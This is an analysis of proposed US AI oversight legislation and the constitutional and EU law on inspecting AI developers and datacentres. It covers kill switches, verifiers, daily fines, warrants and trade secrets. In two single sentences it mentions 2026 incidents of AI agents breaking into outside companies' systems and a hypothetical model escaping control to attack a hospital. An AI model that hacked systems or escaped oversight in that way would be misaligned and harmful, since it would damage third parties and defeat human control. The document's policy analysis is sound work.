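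Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI kill switch bill on 16 September, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on either bill.

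A ban on dangerous traits and a kill switch requirement would both need more intrusive inspection than a disclosure law does. To enforce the ban, officials would have to test unreleased models and search for undeclared datacentres. For the kill switch, someone would have to check that it stops the system in use, since a company could demonstrate it on a copy.

### Who should do the inspecting?

The case for civil servants is that they can legally demand documents under threat of punishment and don't depend on the company to renew a contract. They can also compare what they see on site with customs records or intelligence that the government wouldn't share with a private auditor.

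Few people can recognise a disguised training run, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. The EU's AI Office had only 40 people working on AI safety before its main powers took effect. An official who hopes to join a developer later may be reluctant to antagonise one. The NSA or the Energy Department could provide secure facilities and cleared staff. But the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might prefer to exploit a weakness it found in a model rather than warn the developer.

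Political misuse is a more immediate worry because the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee, halt a model. The Commerce Department is already under suspicion in Congress over chip sales to China. It had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). After President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive in November, the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to investigate what he called "corrupt abuse of power" by the Commerce Secretary and his department (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

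The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates the danger that a Secretary could halt one company's model and spare a similar one from a company the president favoured. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by requiring written findings and notice to Congress within three days, but it has no equivalent safeguard against a Secretary who does nothing.

Another model is bank supervision, in which US regulators permanently assign examiners to the largest banks, where they can see routine records and talk to staff without waiting for a scheduled audit. The argument for doing the same at AI developers is that a resident examiner would learn what normal activity looks like and notice when it changed. A 60-day training run could begin and end between two of a private verifier's six-monthly reports, but a resident examiner would probably hear about it. Five examiners at each of six developers would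 take a manageable 30 people, although they would be watching company headquarters and not every datacentre.

Developers have already promised something similar. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would match Anthropic's promise of embedded access for outside evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The advantage of government residents would be that a company couldn't send them home after a disagreement.

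The main objection to resident AI supervisors is that they may adopt the company's point of view, or may see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had good access, but nobody made the bank fix the problems in time. Resident AI supervisors would need deadlines for acting on what they found, or they could also leave problems unfixed.

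Supporters of private verifiers think the market can supply expertise faster than government can. Private organisations can pay higher salaries and compete to develop better tests, while officials supervise a few verifiers instead of testing every model themselves. Fathom (2026), which promotes this approach, called the FRONTIER Act the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. California has already begun to move towards this approach. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 it adopted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

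The cost of audits is unlikely to be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the more demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so a $5 million audit would add 0.15% to that spending.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and Arthur Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be false. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they still were. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes these provisions as a sign that the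 sponsors have learned from finance. A verifier would lose its licence if it approved models that later proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The independence test could also exclude many of the best-qualified people because they have worked for a developer. Verifiers wouldn't have to please their clients if Commerce assigned them to companies and collected the fees itself, but the bill doesn't require this.

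The Trump administration wants no standing inspectorate. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Ten days earlier, Trump had promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. A more moderate version of this position is that the government should act only through the courts, and only when it has evidence against a particular company. Florida is taking this approach by asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This would spare companies that behave well the cost of inspection and the risk that inspectors leak their secrets.

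This works only if somebody notices the problem and speaks up. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Voluntary restraint is also legally risky. Four subscribers to AI chatbots have filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Companies carrying out a duty set by Congress would have a much better defence.

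A mixed system would probably work better than any of these alone. Private specialists could test the models, and a small resident team of officials with the legal power to demand logs could watch for undeclared training. None of the four bills would create such a team.

### Who can impose a daily fine?

A regulator that can impose its own fines can punish a refusal quickly, but the Supreme Court has limited regulators' power to impose fines themselves. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held, six to three, that they had a right to a jury trial in federal court under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves juries in many civil cases.

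The Court first asked whether the claim was "legal in nature", meaning the kind that historically went before a jury. The most important factor was the remedy. Money meant to punish or deter, rather than to restore what someone lost, is a legal remedy. The Court then considered an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as taxes, immigration and public benefits that Congress may leave to an agency. It found securities fraud too similar to ordinary fraud to qualify. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules.

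Hawley's bill doesn't specify who would impose its fine of at least $1 million a day. If a developer withheld its training data for 100 days, the Energy Department might hold an internal hearing and order it to pay $100 million. The developer would then have a strong argument for a jury under *Jarkesy*, because the government would have lost no money and the fine would therefore be a punishment. The department could reply that a duty to give training data to the government has no historical counterpart and resembles the safety rules in *Atlas Roofing*. The department might win, but the case would take far longer than a training run.

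Hawley's bill uses the phrase "shall be fined", which is typical of criminal statutes, so a court could read the fine as criminal. Prosecutors would then have to prove the violation to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), which concerned a fine of up to $50,000 a day, the Supreme Court held that the jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. That would include the number of days the violation lasted.

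Appeals courts have disagreed about how far *Jarkesy* extends. In 2025 one threw out the Federal Communications Commission's $57 million fine against AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Another upheld a similar fine against Verizon, reasoning that the company could have refused to pay and had a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases.

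The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute because the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, has to sue for the fine. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the company had broken the law and a judge could then set the amount. The company might not pay until years after it refused access. But the Attorney General could also ask for an injunction ordering the company to give the verifier access, and a judge can grant one without a jury, so *Jarkesy* delays the fine more than the inspection.

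### When refusing is cheaper than revealing a breach

Suppose a developer earns $30 million a day from a model, and its logs would reveal a danger serious enough to justify a 90-day emergency order. Handing over the logs would cost the developer $2.7 billion in sales. It refuses, hoping to hold out for 180 days and then replace the model with a safer one, so that no imminent risk remains. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single continuing violation would be $180 million.

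The evidence might come out in the meantime, perhaps through an employee or a quick injunction. If *F* is the daily fine, *T* the number of days, *L* the loss from being found out and *q* the chance that this happens despite the refusal, then refusing is cheaper when

*F* × *T* < (1 − *q*) × *L*

With these numbers, the company gains by refusing unless the chance of exposure is above 93%. At a 50% chance, the fine would have to exceed $7.5 million a day to make refusal the worse choice. Warner's minimum fine would total $18 million over the 180 days, about 14 hours of sales. Even the EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would be only about $330 million if this model were the company's sole product.

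A court might raise the total by counting each withheld set of records as a separate violation. Executives may also care more about their reputations than this calculation assumes. But a company that only wants to finish a forbidden training run needs much less time. The run in the earlier example costs about $144 million in rented chips, and refusing access for all 60 days would add at most $60 million in penalties under the FRONTIER Act. A company willing to break the law for the model would probably pay that.

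Faster court orders would do more to change this than larger fines. If a judge could order access within two weeks, the company would have little time to finish the run or replace the model. Hawley's ban on releasing a model without cooperating is also a good idea in principle, since the company would lose sales for as long as it refused. But the penalty for ignoring the ban is the same minimum of $1 million a day, and the bill doesn't mention injunctions. Unless a court set a much higher fine, the developer could keep selling the model and pay the fine out of one hour's revenue each day. Congress could fix this by letting the regulator ask a court to halt sales until the company cooperates, or to presume that the missing records would have shown a breach.

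### What could pass

All of these bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. One was apparently Warner's, since *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection stopped a bill of his at about that time.

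Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The FRONTIER Act may have the best chance because it already has sponsors from both parties. Jeffries had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October, but Lau and colleagues report that some future committee chairs opposed one because it could take work away from their committees.

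Congressional committees can investigate AI companies without the proposed powers. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony from these companies for inquiries that could lead to legislation. A committee could ask for training logs, but it couldn't fine a company for withholding them or order it to stop a training run.

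## When can an inspector enter, search or demand answers without consent?

Congress can authorise inspections of datacentres, but the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of companies as well as people. If a company refuses entry, the inspector generally needs a warrant, unless the business belongs to one of the few industries that courts treat as closely regulated. Officials can demand records more easily, provided the company can have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty. In Europe, officials can often enter on the basis of their own agency's decision, which judges mostly review afterwards.

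### Warrants without suspicion

Before 1967, US courts required inspections to be reasonable but did not require officials to have a warrant, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains. The Supreme Court changed this in two cases, both summarised in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals ruling from the Tenth Circuit about dog kennels in Kansas. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant was prosecuted for refusing to admit a housing inspector who had no warrant. The Court held that he was entitled to refuse, because without a warrant an occupant can't tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may search or whether the inspector has proper authority. *See v. City of Seattle* applied the same rule to a fire inspection of a commercial warehouse.

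The Court also made these warrants, called administrative warrants, easy to get. Police who want to search for evidence of a crime must show probable cause to think it is there. A housing inspector only has to show that the visit meets reasonable standards set in advance, based on factors such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector with no complaint and no warrant asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business, and the manager refused. The Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. The government had argued that businesses would hide hazards while inspectors went to get one. The Court answered that a judge can issue the warrant beforehand without telling the business, so the visit will still be a surprise. The warrant assures the owner that the inspection follows a plan with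 neutral criteria rather than an inspector's whim.

An inspector could therefore make a surprise visit to the 50,000-chip Texas site without any evidence against the company. The agency might draw sites at random from a register of datacentres above 10 megawatts and show a judge the result. In *Johnson v. Smith* (D. Kan. 2025), a later stage of the kennel case, both sides agreed that getting a search warrant in Kansas can take 15 minutes or less. At that speed, warrants for twelve visits a year would take about three hours of a judge's time. A federal judge applying a new statute to a datacentre would probably take longer at first.

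An inspection warrant needs a statute that authorises the inspection, so a warrant can't give the FTC an inspection power that Congress hasn't granted it. In *Barlow's*, the Court was considering warrants for inspections that Congress had already authorised. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act mentions inspecting premises, so it might support a warrant while it remains in force.

In 2025, immigration agents asked a federal court in Galveston for an administrative warrant to search a business, including its locked rooms, for people in the country unlawfully. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused (*In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2025). He considered the search criminal in nature because employers can face criminal penalties for hiring unauthorised workers. He also held that agents searching for people must use the federal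 rule on criminal warrants, since the immigration statute authorises no warrants of its own. He found the proposed warrant too general because it would have let agents look anywhere for anyone they suspected. He refused a second, similar application in June, according to Inside Privacy.

An inspector looking for chips and logs would avoid the problem of searching for people. A warrant for every room able to hold a server rack would also be much more specific, though it might cover most of the building. The point about criminal penalties is more worrying, because if the possibility of prosecution made an inspection a criminal search, inspections under any compute law with prison terms would require probable cause, and the agency could not choose sites at random.

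That reading probably goes too far. The Supreme Court has allowed regulatory inspections that may also uncover crimes, and a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. But inspectors can't use a routine visit to avoid the rules on criminal searches. According to Justia, the Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) that fire investigators who find probable cause to suspect arson need a criminal warrant to search further for evidence. Likewise, inspectors who found smuggled chips during a routine count would have to get a criminal warrant before searching the offices for proof of who had bought them.

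### Is AI training a closely regulated industry?

The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in four industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It reasoned that people who enter these trades know the government watches them closely, so they can't expect much privacy from inspectors. Even in these industries, inspectors may not be allowed to use force. In *Colonnade Catering* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom. The Court said that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections, but that the statute only let the government fine a caterer who refused.

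*New York v. Burger* (1987) set the present test. Police had entered a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, copied the identification numbers of vehicles and parts, and found that some were stolen. The Court held that junkyards were closely regulated, and that a warrantless inspection of such a business is reasonable if:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- warrantless inspections are necessary to further that regulation;
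- the law makes inspections regular and limited enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

A Los Angeles ordinance let police demand to see a hotel's guest register on the spot, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to add hotels to the list of closely regulated industries, so owners were entitled to pre-compliance review, meaning a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face a penalty.

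The Tenth Circuit drew four factors from these cases for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated. It used them to revive a challenge to surprise inspections brought by the owners of a bird-dog training business, and sent the case back for trial. The federal district court in Kansas then ruled for the owners. On three of the four factors, the case for treating frontier AI training as closely regulated is no stronger than it was for dog training.

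| Factor | Kansas boarding and training kennels | Frontier AI training in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| History of warrantless inspections | 34 years, which the court gave little weight | None in the United States |
| Extent of regulation | Detailed rules on housing, cleaning, feeding and care; this favoured the state | Mostly duties to disclose |
| Similar inspections in other states | Allowed in nine states, compared with 38 that had laws like the one in *Burger* | California's and New York's laws give no right of entry |
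| Danger if unregulated | The state conceded that running a kennel isn't inherently dangerous | Possibly catastrophic, though experts disagree |

The case for treating AI training as closely regulated depends on the last row. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Supreme Court said that a test based only on an industry's history of regulation would be absurd, because it could never cover a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power. The Tenth Circuit agrees that a substantial new threat can make up for a lack of such history. A government lawyer could point to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and to developers' own warnings about catastrophic risk. The lawyer could also compare AI chips to guns. The Court upheld inspections of gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972) partly because the inspections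 kept weapons in traceable channels, and checking the serial numbers of AI chips has the same purpose.

The developer's lawyers would reply that nuclear power came with licences, design rules and federal inspectors, whereas American AI law mostly asks companies to publish documents. Congress couldn't make AI a closely regulated industry just by passing an inspection clause, because in *Patel* the Court did not count the disputed inspection rule as evidence that hotels were closely regulated. Otherwise, every inspection law would justify itself. The lawyers could add that a reactor is dangerous while it runs, but much of a model's danger arises after training, when someone uses it.

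A compute provider would have an even stronger argument, because courts define an industry narrowly. The Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, held in 2023 that it had to consider charter fishing separately from commercial fishing. A provider that also rents servers to hospitals and shops could argue that its industry is datacentres, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

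If an agency tried a warrantless inspection today, it would probably lose in court. If Congress first created a detailed licensing system for training above a high compute threshold, and made findings about the danger, a court might accept that the few licensed developers were closely regulated. It would be much less likely to accept this for every datacentre where they rent chips.

Warrantless visits also have to be necessary. The Tenth Circuit asks for evidence from practice that ordinary warrants don't work. No American agency has such evidence, because none has run compute inspections. The need isn't obvious either. A company can't move thousands of chips in the time it takes to get a warrant. It could stop a hidden training run within seconds, but it could do that whether or not the inspector had a warrant. The best counterargument is that in *Dewey* the Supreme Court accepted Congress's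 judgement that requiring warrants would frustrate mine inspections.

The requirement that the law be an adequate substitute for a warrant is easier to meet. The mining law required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines. Kansas inspected kennels every 15 to 24 months if they had passed their last three inspections, and every 3 to 12 months if they had failed one of the last two. The trial court found that schedule adequate, although it struck down the surprise inspections for other reasons. Congress could similarly set a range for the number of visits each year and have the exact dates chosen at random.

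Requiring companies to consent in advance might not help either. Kansas treated anyone who accepted a kennel licence as having agreed to surprise inspections. A court ruled that because the inspections were unconstitutional, the state couldn't make a compulsory licence depend on accepting them. The same clause in a licence to train large models would face the same objection.

### Meters and regular reports

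A sealed power meter keeps sending readings after the inspector has left. The Fifth Circuit's fishing case concerned a similar device, a tracker that charter boats had to carry to report their location to the government. The court said the requirement appeared to be a search. A meter that sends readings from the Texas site to a regulator may well count as one too, so the company should get a chance to contest the order before installation. Some delay would not undermine the meter's purpose, because a meter doesn't depend on surprise.

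Courts disagree about rules that require companies to file data regularly. Judge Colleen McMahon upheld New York City's trip-reporting rules for hired cars on 10 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). The chauffeur company Wheely had objected to filing a monthly record of every journey. Giannotti (2026), in *Privacy 'an asymmetrical risk' for the rich*, reports that the record includes pick-up and drop-off points to within three feet. In 2019, a federal court blocked a New York law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over hosts' details every month. EPIC's *Federal Court* (2019) reports that the court relied on *Patel* and wrote that such a demand on a whole industry would once have been "unthinkable under the Fourth Amendment".

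McMahon ruled on two independent grounds, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Wheely. She found that hired cars are a closely regulated industry, and that companies can challenge the rules in a state court before paying a penalty. The Chamber replies that the number of rules alone can't make an industry closely regulated, because almost any modern industry would then qualify. Wheely (2026) also argues in its appeal that hired cars are not "intrinsically dangerous".

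The Chamber's objection to the second ground is stronger. Pre-compliance review normally lets a judge narrow a particular demand, but New York's rule requires every record from everyone indefinitely, so a judge has no particular demand to narrow. The reasoning may also be circular, because if the right to challenge the rule makes it constitutional, every challenge will fail.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) lists the appeal to the Second Circuit as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Wheely's chief executive said in August that he was prepared to go to the Supreme Court. If McMahon's second ground survives, regulators will find it easier to make compute providers report each customer's chip-hours every month. If the appeals court rejects both grounds, a law of that kind will probably need to require less, perhaps covering only customers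 above a set share of the compute threshold. A developer would have a weaker case against reporting its own training total, because the Supreme Court allowed agencies to require reports about a company's own conduct long before *Patel*.

### Demands for records

The looser test for records comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had told salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need to suspect a breach, and the Court said that officials may check that a company is obeying the law even out of "official curiosity".

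Under a statute that limited training compute, a subpoena for 60 days of the Texas site's job logs would easily pass this test, but a demand for every email the company had ever sent would probably be too broad. The test depends more on the agency's authority than on any suspicion it may have, so the FTC would struggle to get the same logs over a compute breach alone.

A company must still be able to object to a demand for records before it is punished for refusing. In *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025), the Fifth Circuit considered a Texas law that required companies to let the state attorney general see their records "immediately". A company that refused could lose the right to do business in Texas, and the responsible manager could go to jail for up to 180 days. The attorney general argued that companies had enough protection because he would have to go to court to impose a penalty.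 The court disagreed, because by the time of a penalty case the company has already had to choose whether to comply, and if it loses, it can't avoid punishment by handing over the records.

The Texas Supreme Court had ruled that companies could seek a protective order before any penalty applied. The Fifth Circuit therefore lifted the injunction against the attorney general and sent the case back. If a law gives companies no chance to object before a penalty applies, the legislature can fix it by adding a short procedure for objections.

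That procedure would make daily fines a weaker deterrent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused access throughout a 60-day training run would risk up to $60 million in fines. If a judge took 30 days to consider its objection, and the fine could start only after the ruling, the maximum would be $30 million. If the review took 60 days, the developer would face no fine for refusing access during the training run.

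The law should preserve the evidence while a company challenges a demand for it. In *Patel* the Court suggested that officers could guard a hotel's register until a judge had heard the owner's objections. For training logs, the law could require the company to deposit a sealed copy on the day it receives the demand. The judge would then decide only whether officials may open it. The company could still finish the training run, but it would find it harder to destroy the record.

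### Answers from companies and their staff

The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give testimony that could be used to convict them of a crime. Companies have had no such privilege since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), so an AI developer can't withhold its logs on the ground that they prove a breach. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the employee in charge of the records can't withhold them either, even if producing them might incriminate that employee. But if the employee is tried, prosecutors may not tell the jury that the employee personally handed over the records.

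Spoken answers are different because they come from individuals. An engineer asked whether they deleted the record of a run may refuse to answer if the truth could lead to their prosecution. The company still has to answer written questions in a civil investigation, so it must appoint someone who can do so without incriminating themselves. Federal prosecutors can get a court order forcing the engineer to testify, but they can't use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the engineer.

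Adding prison terms to a compute law would probably make more people refuse to answer questions in interviews. Giving junior staff immunity from prosecution if they cooperate would help inspectors most when only a few employees know what the chips were running.

### When a right of entry becomes a taking

The government may have to compensate owners even for a reasonable right of entry, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held, six to three, that the rule was a taking because it took away the owners' right to keep people out, even though the organisers came only at certain times.

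The Court made exceptions that should protect ordinary inspections. A search that is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment is not a taking. The government may also make access a condition of a licence or permit, if the condition is connected to the risk the licence addresses and roughly proportionate to it. The Court expected most health and safety inspections to meet this standard. The government would therefore owe no compensation under *Cedar Point* if it used a warrant for a one-day chip count at the Texas site.

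Stationing an official at the site all year would be harder to justify, since that is more access than the California organisers had. The government would argue that permanent presence is a proportionate condition of a licence for a dangerous activity. The company would answer that training a model is ordinary business, not a special benefit from the state. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as such a benefit. As with the warrant rules, the result may depend on how dangerous the court thinks frontier training is.

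Like the union organisers, private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act are private people whom the law requires a company to admit. But a court would probably treat their visits as inspections, because the developer would choose its verifier and the visits would be for safety.

Who owns a required meter affects whether it counts as a taking of property. *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) held that a cable company's small permanent installation on a landlord's building was a taking. The Court distinguished rules that make owners install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors. Congress could avoid a taking by requiring the datacentre to buy and own the meter, with a seal that only an inspector may break.

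If the government lost, it could usually keep its access by paying for it. The rent for an inspector's desk is trivial compared with the cost of running the site. Destroying chips to look for tampering would be more expensive, and the government would have to pay for the chips if a court treated their destruction as a taking.

### What a US statute would need

If courts don't accept that AI training is closely regulated, Congress can still authorise surprise inspections. A law with the following provisions would have a good chance of surviving:

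- an express power to inspect named kinds of premises, including those of compute providers;
- administrative warrants, which judges can issue before the visit without notice to the company;
- neutral grounds for choosing a site, such as its size, the time since the last visit, a random draw or an unexplained meter reading;
- limits on which rooms, equipment and records inspectors may examine, and a rule on when they need a criminal warrant;
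- a few days to object to a demand for records, with a sealed copy held in the meantime and fines that start only after a ruling;
- meters that the datacentre owns, with a chance to contest the order before installation.

The law should also define an emergency, because officials do not need a warrant when waiting for one would be dangerous. A model that had escaped its developer's control and was attacking a hospital would clearly qualify. A training run approaching a legal cap probably would not if a judge could issue a warrant that afternoon.

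Under these rules, inspectors with a warrant could still arrive unannounced and count chips, as mine inspectors can arrive unannounced without one. The Data Center Moratorium Act's inspection clause doesn't spell out these rules, so courts would have to supply them one lawsuit at a time.

### Entry under European law

European law starts from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. Officials may interfere with these rights if the law allows it and doing so is necessary for a legitimate aim such as public safety. The rules on inspecting companies come mostly from competition cases, in which European Commission officials raid offices to look for evidence of cartels.

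In 1987 the chemical company Hoechst refused to admit European Commission officials without a court warrant. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that the European Convention on Human Rights' protection of the home did not cover business premises, but that EU law protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion. If a company resists, the Commission needs help from national authorities and must follow national procedure, which may include getting a judge's authorization. The judge may check whether the planned use of force is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

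The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the Convention, later read Article 8 more broadly, extending its protection to a lawyer's office in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992) and to companies' premises in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). The Court of Justice adjusted its rule in *Roquette Frères* (2002), requiring the Commission to explain to the national judge why it suspected a breach and how serious the suspected breach was. The judge still couldn't demand the Commission's case file.

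The EU's lawmakers used almost the same rule for AI. Under Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, in the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a national judge must promptly check that coercive measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive". The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the suspected breach is and how the company is involved, but cannot demand information from the file or review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

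Suppose the AI Office wants to enter a developer's Dublin office because the developer's chatbot lacks a required label. If Irish law required a judge's approval, the judge could reject a plan to seal the whole office for a month as excessive, but couldn't refuse entry because a letter might have produced the same documents. This limit on the judge's review stops 27 national court systems from applying different standards to the same investigation. However, the company has to take its main objection, that entry was unnecessary, to another court, which will probably hear it after the officials have left.

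Full court review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a warrant, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015). In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 after competition officials inspected a bakery company without a judge's approval. The lack of prior approval was not a breach by itself, but no court had afterwards properly examined whether the inspection was necessary and how far it went. Article 75a probably meets this standard, because the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

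Deutsche Bahn nevertheless won part of its case. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its officials about a suspicion that the inspection decision did not cover. They found documents about it, and the Commission used these to justify further inspections. The Court annulled the decisions ordering those later inspections. Officials may follow up evidence they find by accident, but they can't enter for one purpose with instructions to look for something else.

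The same rule would probably bind the AI Office. If officials inspecting a chatbot's labelling happened to see that the developer had misreported a model's training compute, they could probably open a new inquiry. If they had arrived with instructions to look for training logs, a court might exclude what they found. Deutsche Bahn waited four years for its final judgment, and after a similar wait a ruling would come far too late to affect the training run.

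European law may also be less suited than American law to random visits. A US inspector can get a warrant by showing that a site is due for inspection. If the AI Office picked a site at random, it would have no grounds to give a national judge who asked why it suspected a breach. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the Office might therefore have to reserve forced entry for cases in which a meter reading, a document or an employee has already given it reason to suspect a breach.

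### Compelled answers in Europe

Companies have slightly more protection against questions in the EU than in the United States. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove a breach, but can't make it admit the breach. *Orkem* is a competition case, but it rests on general rights of defence, so it should also apply under the AI Act.

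The AI Office could therefore ask a developer how many chips it used, on what dates and for how many FLOP. These are factual questions, even though the answers might put the model above 10^25 FLOP. The Office probably couldn't require an answer to "Did you split the run between two providers to avoid the threshold?", because that would force the company to confess its purpose. The Office could get much the same evidence by demanding both providers' invoices from the developer.

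Individuals have a fuller right to silence than companies. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), an Italian insider-dealing case, the Court of Justice held that authorities may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could expose them to a criminal penalty, or to an administrative penalty severe enough to count as criminal. The AI Act's fines for model developers fall on companies, so an employee could usually claim this protection only if their answers might expose them to a penalty under another law, such as a national law against destroying evidence.

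## How can trade secrets, model weights and customers' data be protected during an inspection?

Even during a lawful inspection, officials may disclose how a developer trains its models, thieves may use the inspectors' access to steal model weights, and the inspected machines may hold data about people unconnected to the case. These risks need different safeguards, because a duty of confidentiality binds officials but doesn't stop hackers, and a secure room for testing weights doesn't protect a hospital's patient records in the next rack. Inspectors who only need to check compute can avoid much of the risk by collecting compute totals first, then requesting content only from the company under suspicion.

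### When revealing a secret is a taking

The US government may owe a company compensation if officials reveal its trade secrets. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. The EPA could publish some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the protection the law gave the data when the company submitted it.

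| Date of submission | What the law promised | Was disclosure or use by the EPA a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing express | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Protection for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only the limited protection in the amended statute | No, if the EPA kept to those limits |

The Trade Secrets Act, a general law, already made it a crime for officials to disclose secrets without authority, but the Court did not treat this as a promise to Monsanto. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. She thought publishing it would be a taking, and wanted a lower court to look further into whether the EPA could use it internally.

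Congress should therefore decide who may see inspection records, and for what purpose, before the first inspection. Suppose a compute law promised that training logs would stay within the Commerce Department. If an official later passed them to another agency that used them to help a competitor, the developer would have a good legal claim.

The rule for data submitted after 1978 may not apply to surprise inspections. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily, in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. A developer that has to open its logs to an inspector is not doing so voluntarily, unless the inspection is a condition of a licence. Even then, the developer could cite *Horne*, in which the Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisins, an ordinary and harmless product. The government would reply that a frontier model, like a pesticide, can be dangerous.

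A developer probably couldn't use *Monsanto* to block an inspection, because the Court also held that a company can't get an injunction against a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards.

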